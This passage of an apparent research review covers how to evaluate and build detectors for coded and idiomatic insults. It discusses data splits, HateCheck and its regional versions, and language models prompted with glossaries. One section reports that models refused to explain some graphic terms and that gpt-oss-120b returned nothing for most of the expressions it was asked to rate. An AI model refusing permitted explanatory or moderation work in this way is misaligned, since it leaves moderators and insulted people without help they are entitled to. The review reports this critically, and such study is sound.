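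Group membership cannot explain all of the 27.5%. If 60% of a population finds a post toxic, the majority of a group of three will find it toxic 65% of the time, and the majorities of two such groups will disagree 46% of the time. The ratings of members and non-members did differ significantly, so membership explains part of the gap.

In a smaller study, *Suum Cuique* (Khalid, Rusert and Srinivasan, 2022), community members also rejected many existing labels. Two South Asian and two African American Reddit users judged posts that older datasets had labelled as offensive or hateful and that used language typical of the users' own community. Both South Asian users rejected the label for 19 of 23 posts, and both African American users did so for 30 of 50. These rates don't apply to the datasets as a whole, because each community had only two judges and the posts were chosen for their typical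 language. The researchers suggest asking a knowledgeable community member to review such posts, which would cost less than having members label everything.

Members of a targeted group disagree among themselves, which is an argument against relying on membership when choosing annotators. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, 21 people labelled tweets that contained a slur for their own group. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance, was 0.21 for the slur against women, 0.15 for the one against gay people and 0.06 for the one against Black people. They agreed most on whether a use was derogatory, but that score never exceeded 0.33. The annotators had no training and did not see the conversations around the tweets, which must have lowered these figures. One annotator read a tweet about a "lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, and another thought it was nonsense. Davani and colleagues object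 more generally to treating any cultural group's labels as more correct than another's.

The targets of an indirect insult may not know the expression. Many Jews have never heard of "goyslop", for example, but a researcher who studies 4chan has. It makes sense to let people who know an expression decide what it means, whatever group they belong to. Members of the targeted group can then read the explanation and judge how offensive the expression is. Where they disagree, the team should record the split and follow the platform's rules on what to do with the post. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) uses a simpler version of this approach for emotions in African American English and lets only in-group annotators vote on the final label.

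### Annotator welfare

If targeted people make the final decision on labels, they also spend hours reading insults about themselves. They could read less if other annotators labelled the posts first and passed on only those they disagreed about or that contained a glossary entry. In the Slur-Corpus, annotators disagreed on 22% of the comments. The glossary check is necessary because two annotators who both miss an idiom will not disagree about it.

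Palmer and colleagues warned their six student annotators about the material, encouraged them to work in short sessions and checked on them regularly. After every 25 posts, the annotators had to watch a video of cute animals, and the researchers paid them for that time. The students said they enjoyed the videos, but nobody measured whether this reduced the harm.

Teams should also expect some people to drop out. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, 54 people filled in the first survey, but 13 said they did not want to continue and another 20 never finished. Participants could withdraw at any time, had about two weeks for the task, and were encouraged to take breaks. Some of those who dropped out may have been busy, but a team that needs 20 annotators from a targeted group should probably approach at least 50. Annotators should also be able to skip individual posts. One woman in the study did not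 want to judge tweets that also contained slurs for groups she did not belong to.

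## Splitting the data and testing a detector

Developers test a trained classifier on posts that they kept out of its training data, and they usually choose those posts at random. This makes the classifier look better than it is, because most of the insults in the test posts also appear in the training data.

Suppose a developer randomly puts 20% of the posts in the test set, and an expression occurs in five posts. If one of the five is in the test set, the expression is absent from the training data only if the other four are in the test set too, which has a probability of 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. For an expression that occurs in three posts, the probability is 4%. A random test set therefore contains few unseen expressions, apart from those that occur only once or twice in the dataset.

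### What overall recall hides

Suppose a test set contains 200 insulting posts, and the developer checks which of their expressions also occur in the training data.

| Expression in the post | Insulting posts | Found by the detector | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Also in the training data | 150 | 135 | 90% |
| Unseen | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| All | 200 | 150 | 75% |

An operator who reads only the last row will not know that the detector misses 35 of the 50 insults that use unseen expressions. Overall recall also depends on the share of such insults in the test set. If they made up only 5%, as could easily happen with a random split, the same detector would have a recall of 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 30% = 87%. If they made up half, its recall would be 60%.

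Fifty posts are too few for a precise estimate. Even if the posts were independent, the 95% confidence interval around the 30% detection rate would run from about 19% to 44%. But posts that share an expression are not independent. If the 50 posts contain ten expressions with five posts each, the detector may recognise three expressions and miss the other seven. Adding new expressions would improve the test more than adding posts that repeat the same ones.

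Züfle, Dankers and Titov (2023), in *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation*, looked for the way of splitting a dataset that would be hardest for a classifier. They trained a classifier, which represented each post as a row of numbers, and grouped posts with similar numbers. They used the most isolated groups as the test set, keeping the share of hateful posts the same as in the training set, and trained new classifiers on the remaining posts. On Reddit comments, BERT and three related models had an F1 of about 0.82 for hate with a random split, but mostly between 0 and 0.25 with this one.

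This split approximates the worst case, so results on it do not predict performance on an ordinary platform. Züfle and colleagues also found no simple property of the test posts that explained why they were hard. A developer would learn that the classifier has weaknesses, but not which insults to collect.

### Four ways to split the data

Other splits answer more specific questions.

| Split by | What stays out of the training data | What the test measures |
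|---|---|---|
| Expression | Every post with certain expressions | Whether the detector recognises insults that it did not learn from examples |
| Date | Posts written after a certain day | How a detector trained today might do later |
| Region or community | Posts from one region, country or forum | Whether the detector works for people whose posts it has not seen |
| Data source | A whole dataset or platform | Whether the detector relies on the habits of one collection |

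To split by expression, the developer puts each glossary entry and all its variants, such as "Jew daycare" and "Jewish daycare", in either the training data or the test data. Harmless uses of an expression have to go with the insulting ones. If posts about Android phones stay in the training data while posts that use "Android" as an insult go into the test data, the classifier will learn that the word is harmless. If a post contains two expressions, both entries have to go in the same set. Firoozfar and colleagues also kept posts with the same keyword together when they divided their data.

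Compounds are harder to assign to the training or test set. A classifier trained on "tallcel" may recognise another word by its "-cel" ending, which is useful in practice but easier than recognising "Android" as an insult. The developer could report results for such words separately. Remarks like the one about strong horses contain no fixed expression, so a developer can only keep near-copies and posts from one conversation on the same side of the split.

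The posts used to choose the threshold and other settings also need to share no expressions with the test posts. Otherwise, the developer will be tuning the detector to the test.

Splitting the data by date comes closest to real use, where an operator trains a detector on old posts and runs it on new ones. But many later posts still use old expressions, and topics and the share of offensive posts also change. Developers should therefore also count seen and unseen expressions separately within the later posts.

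A regional split should follow differences in local knowledge, which may not match differences in language. For *aboki*, a sensible split would train on posts from northern Nigeria and test on posts from the south. A detector tested on a different source may also do worse because the labels differ. For example, the Founta tweets and AbuseEval had different annotators and instructions.

### When a language model may already know the test

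A split controls only the developer's own training data. A large language model has already been trained on public text, which may include the test posts and their labels. For example, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) published every sentence of *HateCheck*, a test set for hate speech detectors, on GitHub. A model trained since then could have memorised the answers, and outsiders can rarely check because few companies list their training data.

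The model's training data may also include explanations of an expression from other sources, such as Wiktionary or ADL's entry on "Jewish daycare". This doesn't make the test unfair, since the model would have the same information when used on a platform.

Terms coined after the model's training data ends are a better test of how well it would detect future coinages. Suppose a model finds 90% of insults that use older expressions but only 40% of similar insults that use newer ones. The developer can repeat the test with the glossary's definitions in the prompt. If recall on the newer terms rises to 85%, the model mainly lacked information, and a current glossary would solve most of the problem. If recall stays at 40%, the model cannot apply the definitions.

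It can be hard to show that a term is new to a model. "Goyslop" surged in late 2025 but had been used on forums for years. Companies may also train a model further on text from after its published cut-off date, and a model with web search can look a term up. Asking the model to define the term, without search or example posts, is a useful first check, though a wrong definition does not prove that the term was absent from its training data.

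A test that uses new words soon becomes outdated. The training data of current models probably includes most of the new words that Di Bonaventura and colleagues used, such as "doomscrolling". A team should keep some test posts private and add newer expressions whenever it evaluates a newer model.

### Functional tests and HateCheck

Even a careful split produces one score for many different abilities. A functional test checks a single ability with short sentences written for the purpose, such as whether a detector can tell "I hate" from "I don't hate". Röttger and colleagues built *HateCheck* in four steps:

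1. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 people from 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate. This gave them a list of 59 abilities.
2. They chose 29 with clear correct answers, of which 18 concern hateful sentences and 11 concern harmless ones that look similar. They left out humour because people disagree about when a joke is hateful.
3. They wrote 460 templates, such as "I hate ___", and filled the gaps with the names of seven groups or with slurs. They also wrote 406 sentences without gaps.
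4. Five annotators checked each sentence. The researchers removed unclear sentences and others from the same templates, which left 3,728, of which 69% were hateful.

The table shows how often three detectors gave the correct answer on some of the tests.

| Test | Correct answer | BERT trained on Davidson tweets | BERT trained on Founta tweets | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit hate, such as "___ belong in a zoo" | Hateful | 71% | 61% | 85% |
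| Hate expressed with a slur | Hateful | 60% | 41% | 66% |
| Reclaimed slurs | Harmless | 40% | 33% | 28% |
| Negated hate, such as "No ___ deserves to die" | Harmless | 13% | 12% | 4% |
| Quoting hate to condemn it | Harmless | 27% | 33% | 16% |

Both BERT classifiers had a macro-F1 of about 0.70 on held-out tweets, but this score did not show where they would fail. Their overall accuracy on *HateCheck* was 63% and 60%, lower than the 69% for a detector that flags every sentence. Perspective reached 77%. A fourth detector, the commercial filter SiftNinja, got 96% of the negated sentences right, but only because it rarely flagged anything, and it missed 91% of the hateful sentences.

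These results are from 2020 and early 2021, so they don't describe current detectors, but they show why each hateful test needs a harmless counterpart. A good score on *HateCheck* is weaker evidence than a bad one because, as Röttger and colleagues point out, passing a test shows only that a detector lacks one particular weakness. Developers still need to test on real posts.

### Later versions in other languages

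*Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) extended the tests to ten languages, including Arabic, Hindi, Mandarin and Spanish. Native speakers with experience of hate speech research or annotation wrote the 36,582 sentences. They started from the English sentences but were free to adapt them.

The researchers tested a multilingual classifier they had trained on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese tweets. Its macro-F1 for Spanish was 0.85 on held-out tweets and 0.70 on the new sentences. It did worst in Hindi (0.58) and Arabic (0.59). In Hindi it caught 85% of the implicit hate, more than in any other language, but it also flagged 60% of the positive statements about the same groups. Much of its success with implicit hate probably came from flagging too many sentences.

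For *SGHateCheck*, Ng, Prakash and colleagues (2024) wrote sentences in Malay, Mandarin, Tamil and Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. Local experts helped choose the slurs and target groups. The researchers trained five models on English hate speech, and most did well on held-out posts. On average, the models detected 11% of the hateful sentences in *SGHateCheck*. Even in Singlish, they detected only 28%. Adding Mandarin and Malay training posts raised the average to 41%, but accuracy on harmless sentences fell from 98% to 78%.

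*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) added Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, and also tested large language models. Without further training, OpenAI's o3 (2025) did best, with an F1 between 0.80 in Thai and 0.89 in Indonesian. The models recognised threats and slurs well. They did worst on sentences that quote or mention hate to condemn it, a weakness *HateCheck* had also found in much older detectors. The paper's detailed results do not support its abstract's claim that slang is the hardest part.

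### Why translated templates miss local idioms

The regional versions change the groups and slurs to suit each country. *SEAHateCheck*, for example, includes people living with HIV in the Philippines and Vietnam. But most of the sentence patterns still come from the English original, and a template has to make sense with every group that might fill its gap, as "___ belong in a zoo" does. The Korean remark about skate insults people from one region, and "Kim yeosa" insults women drivers, so neither could become a general template. The method therefore leaves out such insults before translation begins.

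Translation then removes more tests. *Multilingual HateCheck* has no tests for reclaimed slurs or for harmless words that look like slurs, because most of its languages had no direct equivalents. A test of words with two senses would have come closest to covering an insult like "Android". The Singapore team dropped eight Malay and twelve Tamil templates. Translation into Malay also turned an English obscenity telling someone to go away into a wish for their death, which changes what the sentence tests. Test writers who start from English also don't have to ask which local insults have no English counterpart.

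Ng and colleagues tried to make *SEAHateCheck* more natural by having a language model write another 19,802 sentences, using prompts that native speakers helped design. On these, o3's F1 fell from 0.89 to 0.82 in Indonesian and from 0.83 to 0.75 in Tagalog. The new sentences may be harder, but some are also mislabeled. Annotators checked 100 sentences in each language and confirmed the intended label for about 83% in Indonesian and 80% in Tagalog. They thought fewer than half of the Indonesian sentences they checked tested the intended ability.

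To test a detector on local idioms, a team should start from its own glossary and write several sentences for each expression. These invented examples use a translation of the Chinese idiom about a green hat.

| Sentence | Correct answer | What a mistake would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| "His wife cheats on him, the loser." | Offensive | The detector misses even the plain insult |
| "That loser wears a green hat." | Offensive | The detector does not know the idiom |
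| "He wore a green hat to the match." | Harmless | The detector reacts to the words alone |
| "It's cruel to say that he wears a green hat." | Harmless | The detector ignores the condemnation |

The word "loser" could give away the second sentence, so the team should also include versions without it.

### Predicting whether a detector will transfer between countries

A team without local training data can borrow a dataset from another country, but it has to choose which one. Zhou, Karamolegkou and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Compass*, tried to predict the best choice. They trained a multilingual classifier on each of nine datasets from nine countries and tested it on the other eight, which gave 72 results. They then used a ranking program to predict, for each country, which of the other datasets had worked best.

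The program used existing measures of how similar two datasets or languages are, along with two new kinds of information:

- **National values:** Geert Hofstede's surveys score countries from 0 to 100 on six dimensions, such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power. The researchers divided one country's score by the other's, so scores of 80 and 40 gave a ratio of 2.
- **Offensive words:** They compared the word embeddings of translated insults, such as English "clown" and Czech "klaun", and averaged the similarity.

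Adding the value ratios improved the rankings for all three sets of existing measures the researchers started from. With one set, the score for the top three places rose from 52 to 70 out of 100. Also adding offensive words and some further measures of language use raised it to 77. The similarity of offensive words was a poor predictor on its own.

The researchers' best rankings correctly identified 20 of the 27 top-three datasets, while random guessing would get about 10 right. The program ranked the best dataset first only for Turkey, but placed it in the top three for eight of the nine countries. A team could therefore save time by trying three datasets instead of eight.

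The program does not predict how accurate a detector will be, and even the best of eight foreign datasets may be too poor to use. With only nine datasets, the effect of culture is also hard to separate from other differences, since some datasets cover all offensive language and others mainly hate speech or cyberbullying. Zhou and colleagues used labelled posts from the target country to decide when to stop training, which a team without local labels could not do. They also warn against treating countries as culturally uniform. National averages could not help with *aboki*, whose meaning differs within Nigeria.

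### Which figures to report

Many studies leave out results that an operator would need. *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026) summarises a systematic review by Aqsa Iftikhar and Ramesh Kumar Ayyasamy of 56 studies published between 2017 and 2025. Only 30.4% of the studies fully addressed implicit hate, and 35.7% fully reported an analysis of fairness or bias. Studies published after 2022 were about twice as likely to report on fairness as earlier ones. These figures describe what the studies covered, not how well the detectors worked.

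*Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (2026) recommends publishing error rates for each demographic group and the gaps between language communities. An average across groups can mislead, as *When to Invoke* (2026) also argues. On *HateCheck* sentences that differed only in the group they named, the BERT classifier trained on the Davidson tweets averaged 66% accuracy. It scored between 69% and 74% for six of the groups, but 35% for women.

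Any report on a detector should include:

- recall on seen and unseen expressions, with the number of posts and different expressions behind each figure
- recall on indirect insults, separately from open ones
- precision, and the share of harmless uses of the same expressions that the detector flags
- error rates for each targeted group, region and language
- how the developers split the data, when people wrote the posts, and what share of them is offensive
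- for a large language model, the date its training data ends and its recall on newer terms
- the scores of a word list and of a detector that flags everything, on the same test posts

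## Detecting these insults with large language models

A trained classifier contains little information about the world beyond general word use and its labelled examples. A large language model contains more, because its developers trained it on a large share of the public web, including dictionaries, news reports and arguments about slang. *Explain the Flag* (Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Greek word *adelfi*, which means "sister" or "nun" but is also a slur for gay men. A model that has learned all three senses can use the rest of the sentence to choose between them and can explain its choice to a moderator.

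Large language models can also recognize coded language better than people who don't know the code. In *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024) asked 62 crowd workers and four language models whether each of 100 sentences contained a dog whistle. Half of the sentences did. The crowd workers were right 67% of the time, and GPT-4, given no examples, was right 85% of the time. But GPT-4's accuracy fell to 60% when it had to name the dog whistle and 55% when it had to define it. The models sometimes picked out another provocative word in the sentence instead. A yes-or-no score therefore includes answers that are right for the wrong reason, so a test should also require the model to identify the insulting expression and explain what it means.

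Even broad training data cannot include slurs coined after it was collected, and an expression's local meaning may be so rare in the data that the model takes the expression literally. A model that recognises an insult can also badly misjudge its severity.

### Meaning and severity in Bangla

*Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning*, an August 2026 audit, measured the last two problems in Bangla. It tested five models, most of them small, cheap versions such as GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash. It paired 53 Bangla insults with English insults of similar meaning. In the prompt, a fictional student asked what a word meant after someone had used it to insult him. The models explained 89% of the Bangla insults correctly, compared with 97% of the English ones.

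Idioms about the body caused many of the errors. Only one of the five models correctly interpreted a common taunt about small genitals. The other four failed because they translated it word by word, although all five interpreted the English equivalent correctly.

Five native speakers and the models rated the severity of the same 100 Bangla expressions from 1 to 5. The models' average was 3.88, compared with the speakers' 2.99. They overrated some expressions but underrated others.

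| Expression | Native speakers' rating | Models' average rating |
|---|---|---|
| "Go trip and fall" | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| "Uncivilised barbarian" | 1.0 | 4.25 |
| A graphic threat of humiliation | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| A graphic threat about the body | 5.0 | 3.0 |

A platform that removed everything rated 4 or above would delete "go trip and fall" and keep both threats. Subtracting 0.9 from every rating would not help, because it would lower the threats' ratings even further.

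The models labeled 89% of the expressions offensive. This figure doesn't measure false alarms, since every expression on the list was derogatory and a model that always answered "offensive" would have scored 100%. The models also received each expression on its own, without a surrounding sentence. No model labeled the Bangla word for "disabled" offensive. The audit counts this as an error, although the word is an insult only in some uses.

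Different models can err in different directions. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a 2025 comparison in which GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 Chat flagged too much, while Flan-T5 and OPT-IML flagged too little. Each model erred in the same direction across several datasets and prompts. A team should therefore measure its own model's tendency on posts rated by local annotators before setting a cut-off.

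### Repeating a slur while explaining it

The Bangla audit also found that the models repeated the insult in their answers 93% of the time in both languages, which it treats as a safety failure.

That inference is hard to accept. The student in the prompt supplied the word and asked what it meant. An answer that repeats the word, like a dictionary entry, gives him no new insult, while a refusal would leave someone who has just been insulted without help. The equal rates are also unsurprising, because the task was the same in both languages. The model would fail if it directed the word at someone or volunteered new insults.

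A detector often has to repeat the expression, because a moderator can't check a verdict without knowing which words caused it. Kath and colleagues describe a study in which language models cleaned up toxic wording in their explanations and left out the cues a classifier needed to learn from.

In the audit's larger set of 501 expressions, four of the five models refused to explain some graphic sexual terms. None refused to explain "pack of subhumans" or "uncivilised race", which dehumanise whole communities. The refusals seem to depend more on sexual vocabulary than on how much harm an expression does. For a detector, though, the refused terms are the bigger problem, because a refusal gives a moderator no explanation, while the models explained both communal phrases correctly.

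Refusals can remove a large part of a detector's output. One model in the audit, gpt-oss-120b, returned nothing for 78 of the 100 expressions it was asked to rate. In Kruk and colleagues' experiments, Google's service blocked some of Gemini's answers about sentences containing "terrorists" or "groomers". A team should count refusals separately and send those posts to a person. If a model refuses to judge 10 of 100 insulting posts and catches 80 of the other 90, its recall is 80%, but leaving out the refusals would inflate it to 89%.

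### A bare question or a description of codes

The simplest prompt asks only whether a post is offensive. A longer one can also describe how people hide meaning. Firoozfar and colleagues compared these approaches on 2,000 English posts (1,400 from TikTok and 600 from Bluesky), 44.8% of which contained coded language. They tested three models with six prompts, all containing the same four worked examples. One prompt had no classification of codes, four used earlier classifications, and the last used the researchers' own eleven classes. The table shows the share of posts that each model correctly labelled as coded or plain.

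| Classification in the prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5% | 82.2% | 79.8% |
| Disguised names in Chinese (2014) | 76.6% | 78.8% | 77.7% |
| Self-censorship on TikTok (2023) | 76.9% | 80.6% | 79.1% |
| Seven classes of wording that evades moderation (2024) | 79.4% | 81.7% | 80.7% |
| Nine strategies for the same purpose (2024) | 80.5% | 82.3% | 80.3% |
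| The eleven classes | 84.3% | 83.2% | 82.8% |

GPT-5.4 made 430 errors without the eleven classes and 314 with them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made only 20 fewer errors with the classes. The published averages imply that GPT-5.4 found about 60% of the coded posts without the classes and 77% with them. However, it also wrongly flagged more of the plain posts with the classes, about 10% instead of 7%.

All three models did worse with the two oldest classifications than with none. Firoozfar and colleagues think this is because those classifications leave out too many kinds of code. A model may treat an incomplete list as complete and miss anything not on it.

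Another of their experiments suggests that coverage is only part of the explanation. When they removed one class at a time from the prompt, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 1.4 to 2.9 points. Removing the class for words borrowed from another language or script lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, or about 48 posts. But only ten posts in the collection contained that kind of code, so most of the new errors must have been on other posts. Changing a prompt can evidently have effects largely unrelated to the text added or removed. A team should therefore test each new version on labelled posts, even when the change looks like an obvious improvement.

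The researchers also tried four older methods. Two simple classifiers, trained on counts of words or letter sequences, reached 68%. Two methods that needed no labels reached 52% and 59%, while calling every post plain would have scored 55%. The test was hard for the trained classifiers because no search keyword occurred in both their training and test posts. The comparison includes no BERT-type classifier, so it doesn't show that a prompted model beats a good trained classifier.

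For insults, the results on particular kinds of code matter more than the overall accuracy. Among posts that give an ordinary word a new agreed meaning, as with "Android", GPT-5.4 flagged 56% when the prompt had no classification and 71% when it included the eleven classes. The figure rose from 52% to 82% for newly built words, and from 65% to 76% for euphemisms and vague descriptions. Even with the best prompt, GPT-5.4 missed nearly three in ten posts of the kind most like a coined slur. The model only had to decide whether a post was coded, not whether it was insulting.

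OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since this experiment. The prompt may improve their scores less, just as it improved Claude Sonnet 4.6's score less than that of GPT-5.4, which started lower.

### Coded reviews in Chinese

Firoozfar and colleagues repeated the test on 800 Chinese reviews from Google Maps without adapting their prompts. The reviews come from *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (Wan, Li and Huang, 2026). In the example behind the title, a customer writes *bao chi* ("newspaper eat") about a restaurant because it sounds like *bu hao chi* ("not tasty") spoken quickly. Other customers put a chilli emoji next to a chicken emoji, because "spicy chicken" (*la ji*) sounds like the word for "trash".

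All three models did worse on these reviews than on the English posts, but they gained more from the eleven classes:

| Model | No classification | The eleven classes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 58.3% | 70.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.9% | 80.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 54.9% | 62.9% |

Without a classification, DeepSeek V4 was barely better than guessing, since about half of the 800 reviews were coded. The averages imply that GPT-5.4 found about 17% of the coded reviews with no classification and about 42% with the eleven classes. All four of the earlier classifications also helped every model in this test. An incomplete list is therefore not always harmful, and may be most useful where the model would otherwise detect very little.

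Wan and colleagues got much higher recall from smaller models in their own test, where GPT-5-mini found 80% of the coded reviews and Gemini 2.5 Flash found 92%. Their prompt defined coded language and gave examples of the Chinese codes, so the higher recall suggests that examples in the right language help more than a general description written for English. The comparison is loose because the two teams used different samples. Some of the prompt's examples may also have appeared again in the test, because the 900 coded reviews in the full collection contain only 184 different coded expressions.

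When coded posts are rare, even a model with high recall can raise more false alarms than correct detections. Wan and colleagues read 5,391 restaurant reviews and found coded language in 19 of them, or 0.35%. Their collection of 7,744 reviews has a far higher share because they searched for more coded reviews. Gemini's precision of 67% on this collection implies that it wrongly flagged about 6% of the plain reviews. At that rate, among 10,000 ordinary reviews, it would find about 32 of the 35 coded ones and raise about 594 false alarms, for a precision of 5%. Its precision on ordinary reviews may be somewhat higher, since the search also brought in plain reviews that looked coded.

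A code can be harder to identify when it is an ordinary phrase. Wan and colleagues asked DeepSeek V3.2 to identify the type of code in each review. Its F1 was 0.74 for strings of nonsense, which are easy to notice, but 0.47 for the most common type, existing phrases that sound like something else. F1 was even lower for emoji (0.42) and codes that pass through another language (0.40), but the collection has few examples of either.

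This collection cannot show how well a model handles local idioms. Wan and colleagues left out dialect and jargon unless the writer had disguised the meaning through sound, spelling or symbols. For example, they rejected a Beijing expression for pulling strings because its meaning is plain to anyone who knows the dialect. By the same rule, the green hat idiom would probably not count as coded.

### Looking up the glossary entry

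Knowing that people sometimes give words a second meaning does not tell a model what "Android" means. A glossary can supply that meaning at the moment the model needs it:

1. Software searches the post for every expression in the glossary, including plurals and other inflected forms.
2. It adds the matching entries to the prompt, with their harmless senses as well as the insulting ones.
3. The model decides which sense the writer is using.
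4. A separate prompt asks the model to judge the whole post without the glossary, because many insults contain no listed expression.

The search in the first step matters because models do worse when they are given the whole glossary. Wang, Underwood and Sun (2026), in *From Utterances to Networks*, tested four small open models on 1,333 Reddit comments, using slang glossaries written by the forums' moderators. When the prompt contained one term and its definition, the best model decided whether a comment used the term in that sense with an F1 of 93.4%. Its F1 fell to 84.0% when the prompt contained the forum's whole glossary. Llama 3.1, the weakest model with the full glossary, fell from 86.6% to 63.2%.

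The second task was also harder in itself because the model had to find the terms as well as interpret them. The researchers blame the long prompts, which often led the models to add commentary instead of just answering. For their main study, they had software find the terms first and gave the model only the matching definitions. Few of the terms are insults, but choosing between two senses of "book" is much like choosing between two senses of "soy", which can mean a bean or mock a man as weak and effeminate.

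Kruk and colleagues used definitions in this way to build a collection of dog whistles. They started with about 7 million passages from Reddit and the US Congress that contained an expression from Mendelsohn and colleagues' glossary. For a sample of 100,000, they gave GPT-4 the expression, its coded meaning and a set of passages, and asked which passages used it in the coded sense. They did this three times and kept the 16,550 passages that GPT-4 chose every time.

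In a preliminary test on 124 hand-labelled examples, about 96% of the passages that GPT-4 selected were really coded. When the researchers checked 400 passages from the finished collection, the figure was 85%. The preliminary test was probably too easy, because it covered only 13 dog whistles and left out the examples on which the two annotators disagreed. Requiring three identical answers also lowers recall, because it discards every coded passage for which GPT-4 gave differing answers. This is acceptable for collecting training examples, but not for a detector that has to find as many insults as possible.

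About 4% of the 400 passages were errors in which the writer used the expression as a dog whistle, but with a different coded meaning from the one in the glossary. For example, the glossary lists "terrorist" as a code for Muslims, but some Reddit users meant liberals. Most of the other errors were passages that mentioned the coded meaning to criticise it, such as a speech in Congress warning against a war on Islam. The prompt should therefore list every known hostile sense and instruct the model to judge separately whether the writer endorses the one they refer to.

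### What a glossary adds to a current model

Liartis and colleagues measured how much a glossary improves detection. They built glossaries of derogatory terms from Wiktionary, with 3,904 entries in English, 1,644 in French and 288 in Greek. Their system follows the four steps above and flags a tweet if either the glossary check or the separate prompt finds hate speech. They tested it with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and with small models based on Llama, on 1,600 tweets that people from online safety organisations had labelled.

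| Language and model | Precision, without and with glossary | Recall, without and with glossary | F1, without and with glossary |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, Claude | 93%, 92% | 76%, 89% | 0.84, 0.90 |
| English, Llama | 87%, 82% | 78%, 82% | 0.82, 0.82 |
| French, Claude | 96%, 96% | 86%, 91% | 0.91, 0.93 |
| French, Llama | 93%, 92% | 53%, 73% | 0.67, 0.81 |
| Greek, Claude | 76%, 75% | 87%, 92% | 0.81, 0.83 |
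| Greek, Llama | 85%, 82% | 75%, 86% | 0.80, 0.84 |

The glossary raised recall in every case, usually with little loss of precision. Some gain was certain, because the glossary check can only add flags. The definition of hate speech also favours the glossary. It covers slurs used without attacking the group, as when someone calls a friend a "sissy", while the separate prompt looked mainly for attacks on groups. When the researchers changed that prompt to look for derogatory terms too, its scores improved slightly but stayed below those of the full system, so the glossary probably adds something that a better prompt would not.

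Liartis and colleagues also argue that the glossary helps with rare and newly coined terms. This is plausible, but they did not test such terms separately. The system can look up a word only after Wiktionary's volunteers have described it. Claude selected the English and French entries and wrote their descriptions, and experts checked only a tenth of them, so some local senses may be missing or wrong.

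The annotators also rated the system's explanations. With Claude, the explanations averaged 4.2 out of 5 for content in English and 3.4 in Greek. The most common complaints were irrelevant information and excessive length. The explanations tended to be worst when the system had wrongly flagged a tweet, because the model then tried to justify calling a harmless remark offensive. A detailed explanation is therefore not a reliable sign to moderators that the verdict is right.

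### Example posts and further training

A prompt can also include example posts with the correct answers. When Kruk and colleagues tested whether models could tell if a sentence contained a dog whistle, examples raised Gemini's accuracy from 81% to 87% but lowered GPT-3.5's from 80% to 76%. Examples were more useful for explaining what the dog whistle meant. All four models improved, and Gemini's share of correct definitions rose from 67% to 74%. De Kock and colleagues, who studied extremist forums, also found that a model wrote much better definitions of a word when given ten posts containing it.

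Further training uses thousands of labelled examples instead of a few. In *Cracking the Code*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2025) compared it with prompting on three datasets of implicit hate: ToxiCN, a collection of Chinese forum posts; ElSherief and colleagues' English tweets; and ISHate, which combines English posts from seven older datasets. The researchers sorted the codes into irony, metaphor, pun, idiom, abbreviation and argot (a group's private vocabulary), then added names, explanations or examples of these six types to the prompts.

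They also trained a simple classifier without changing the language model itself. The classifier uses the numbers that the model calculates internally when it processes each post. The table shows F1 scores for a Chinese version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. The first row is calculated from the share of hateful posts in each dataset.

| Method | ToxiCN | ElSherief and colleagues' tweets | ISHate |
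|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging every post | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| Prompt without code types | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Best prompt with code types | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Classifier trained on the model's numbers | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Best such classifier with code types | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

Describing the code types in Llama 2's prompts had mixed effects, but none of the prompts did clearly better than flagging everything. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and a current model would surely do better, so these results are weak evidence about prompting today. Training made a much larger difference than describing the codes. In Bokaei and colleagues' Persian study, training also improved Llama 3's results a great deal.

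In the trained classifiers, the code types added another 0.04 to 0.06. The true gain is probably smaller, because the last row shows the best of 21 versions and the researchers compared them on the test results. With Baichuan 2, the other large model in the study, many versions did worse than the classifier without code types.

Giving a model more information about codes can also cause false alarms. One of the models wrongly flagged a harmless Chinese post that used the abbreviation "xswl", roughly "LOL". Wei and colleagues explain that a model given a list of codes is more likely to treat an ordinary abbreviation as a sign of hate. Including examples of harmless uses of each code in the prompt might reduce these errors, for the same reason that a classifier needs such examples in its training data.

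### Several models in discussion

Some designs divide the work between several copies of a language model, each with its own instructions. In *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak, 2026), a "moderator" judges the post first. If it is unsure, it consults a "community agent" for the group the post is about. The software creates this agent by looking up Wikipedia articles about the group. For a post calling for a return to how things used to be in the American South, the software would find articles on slavery and racial segregation. The moderator then makes the final decision.

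The researchers tested the design on 600 texts from ToxiGen, 100 for each of six groups, and used Gemini 2.5 Flash throughout.

| Method | Hateful texts found | Harmless texts left alone |
|---|---|---|
| A single question | 42.2% | 97.7% |
| The question with worked examples | 51.3% | 96.5% |
| Instructions to reason step by step | 59.3% | 95.5% |
| Moderator without consultation | 35.2% | 100% |
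| Moderator with consultation | 75.0% | 96.9% |

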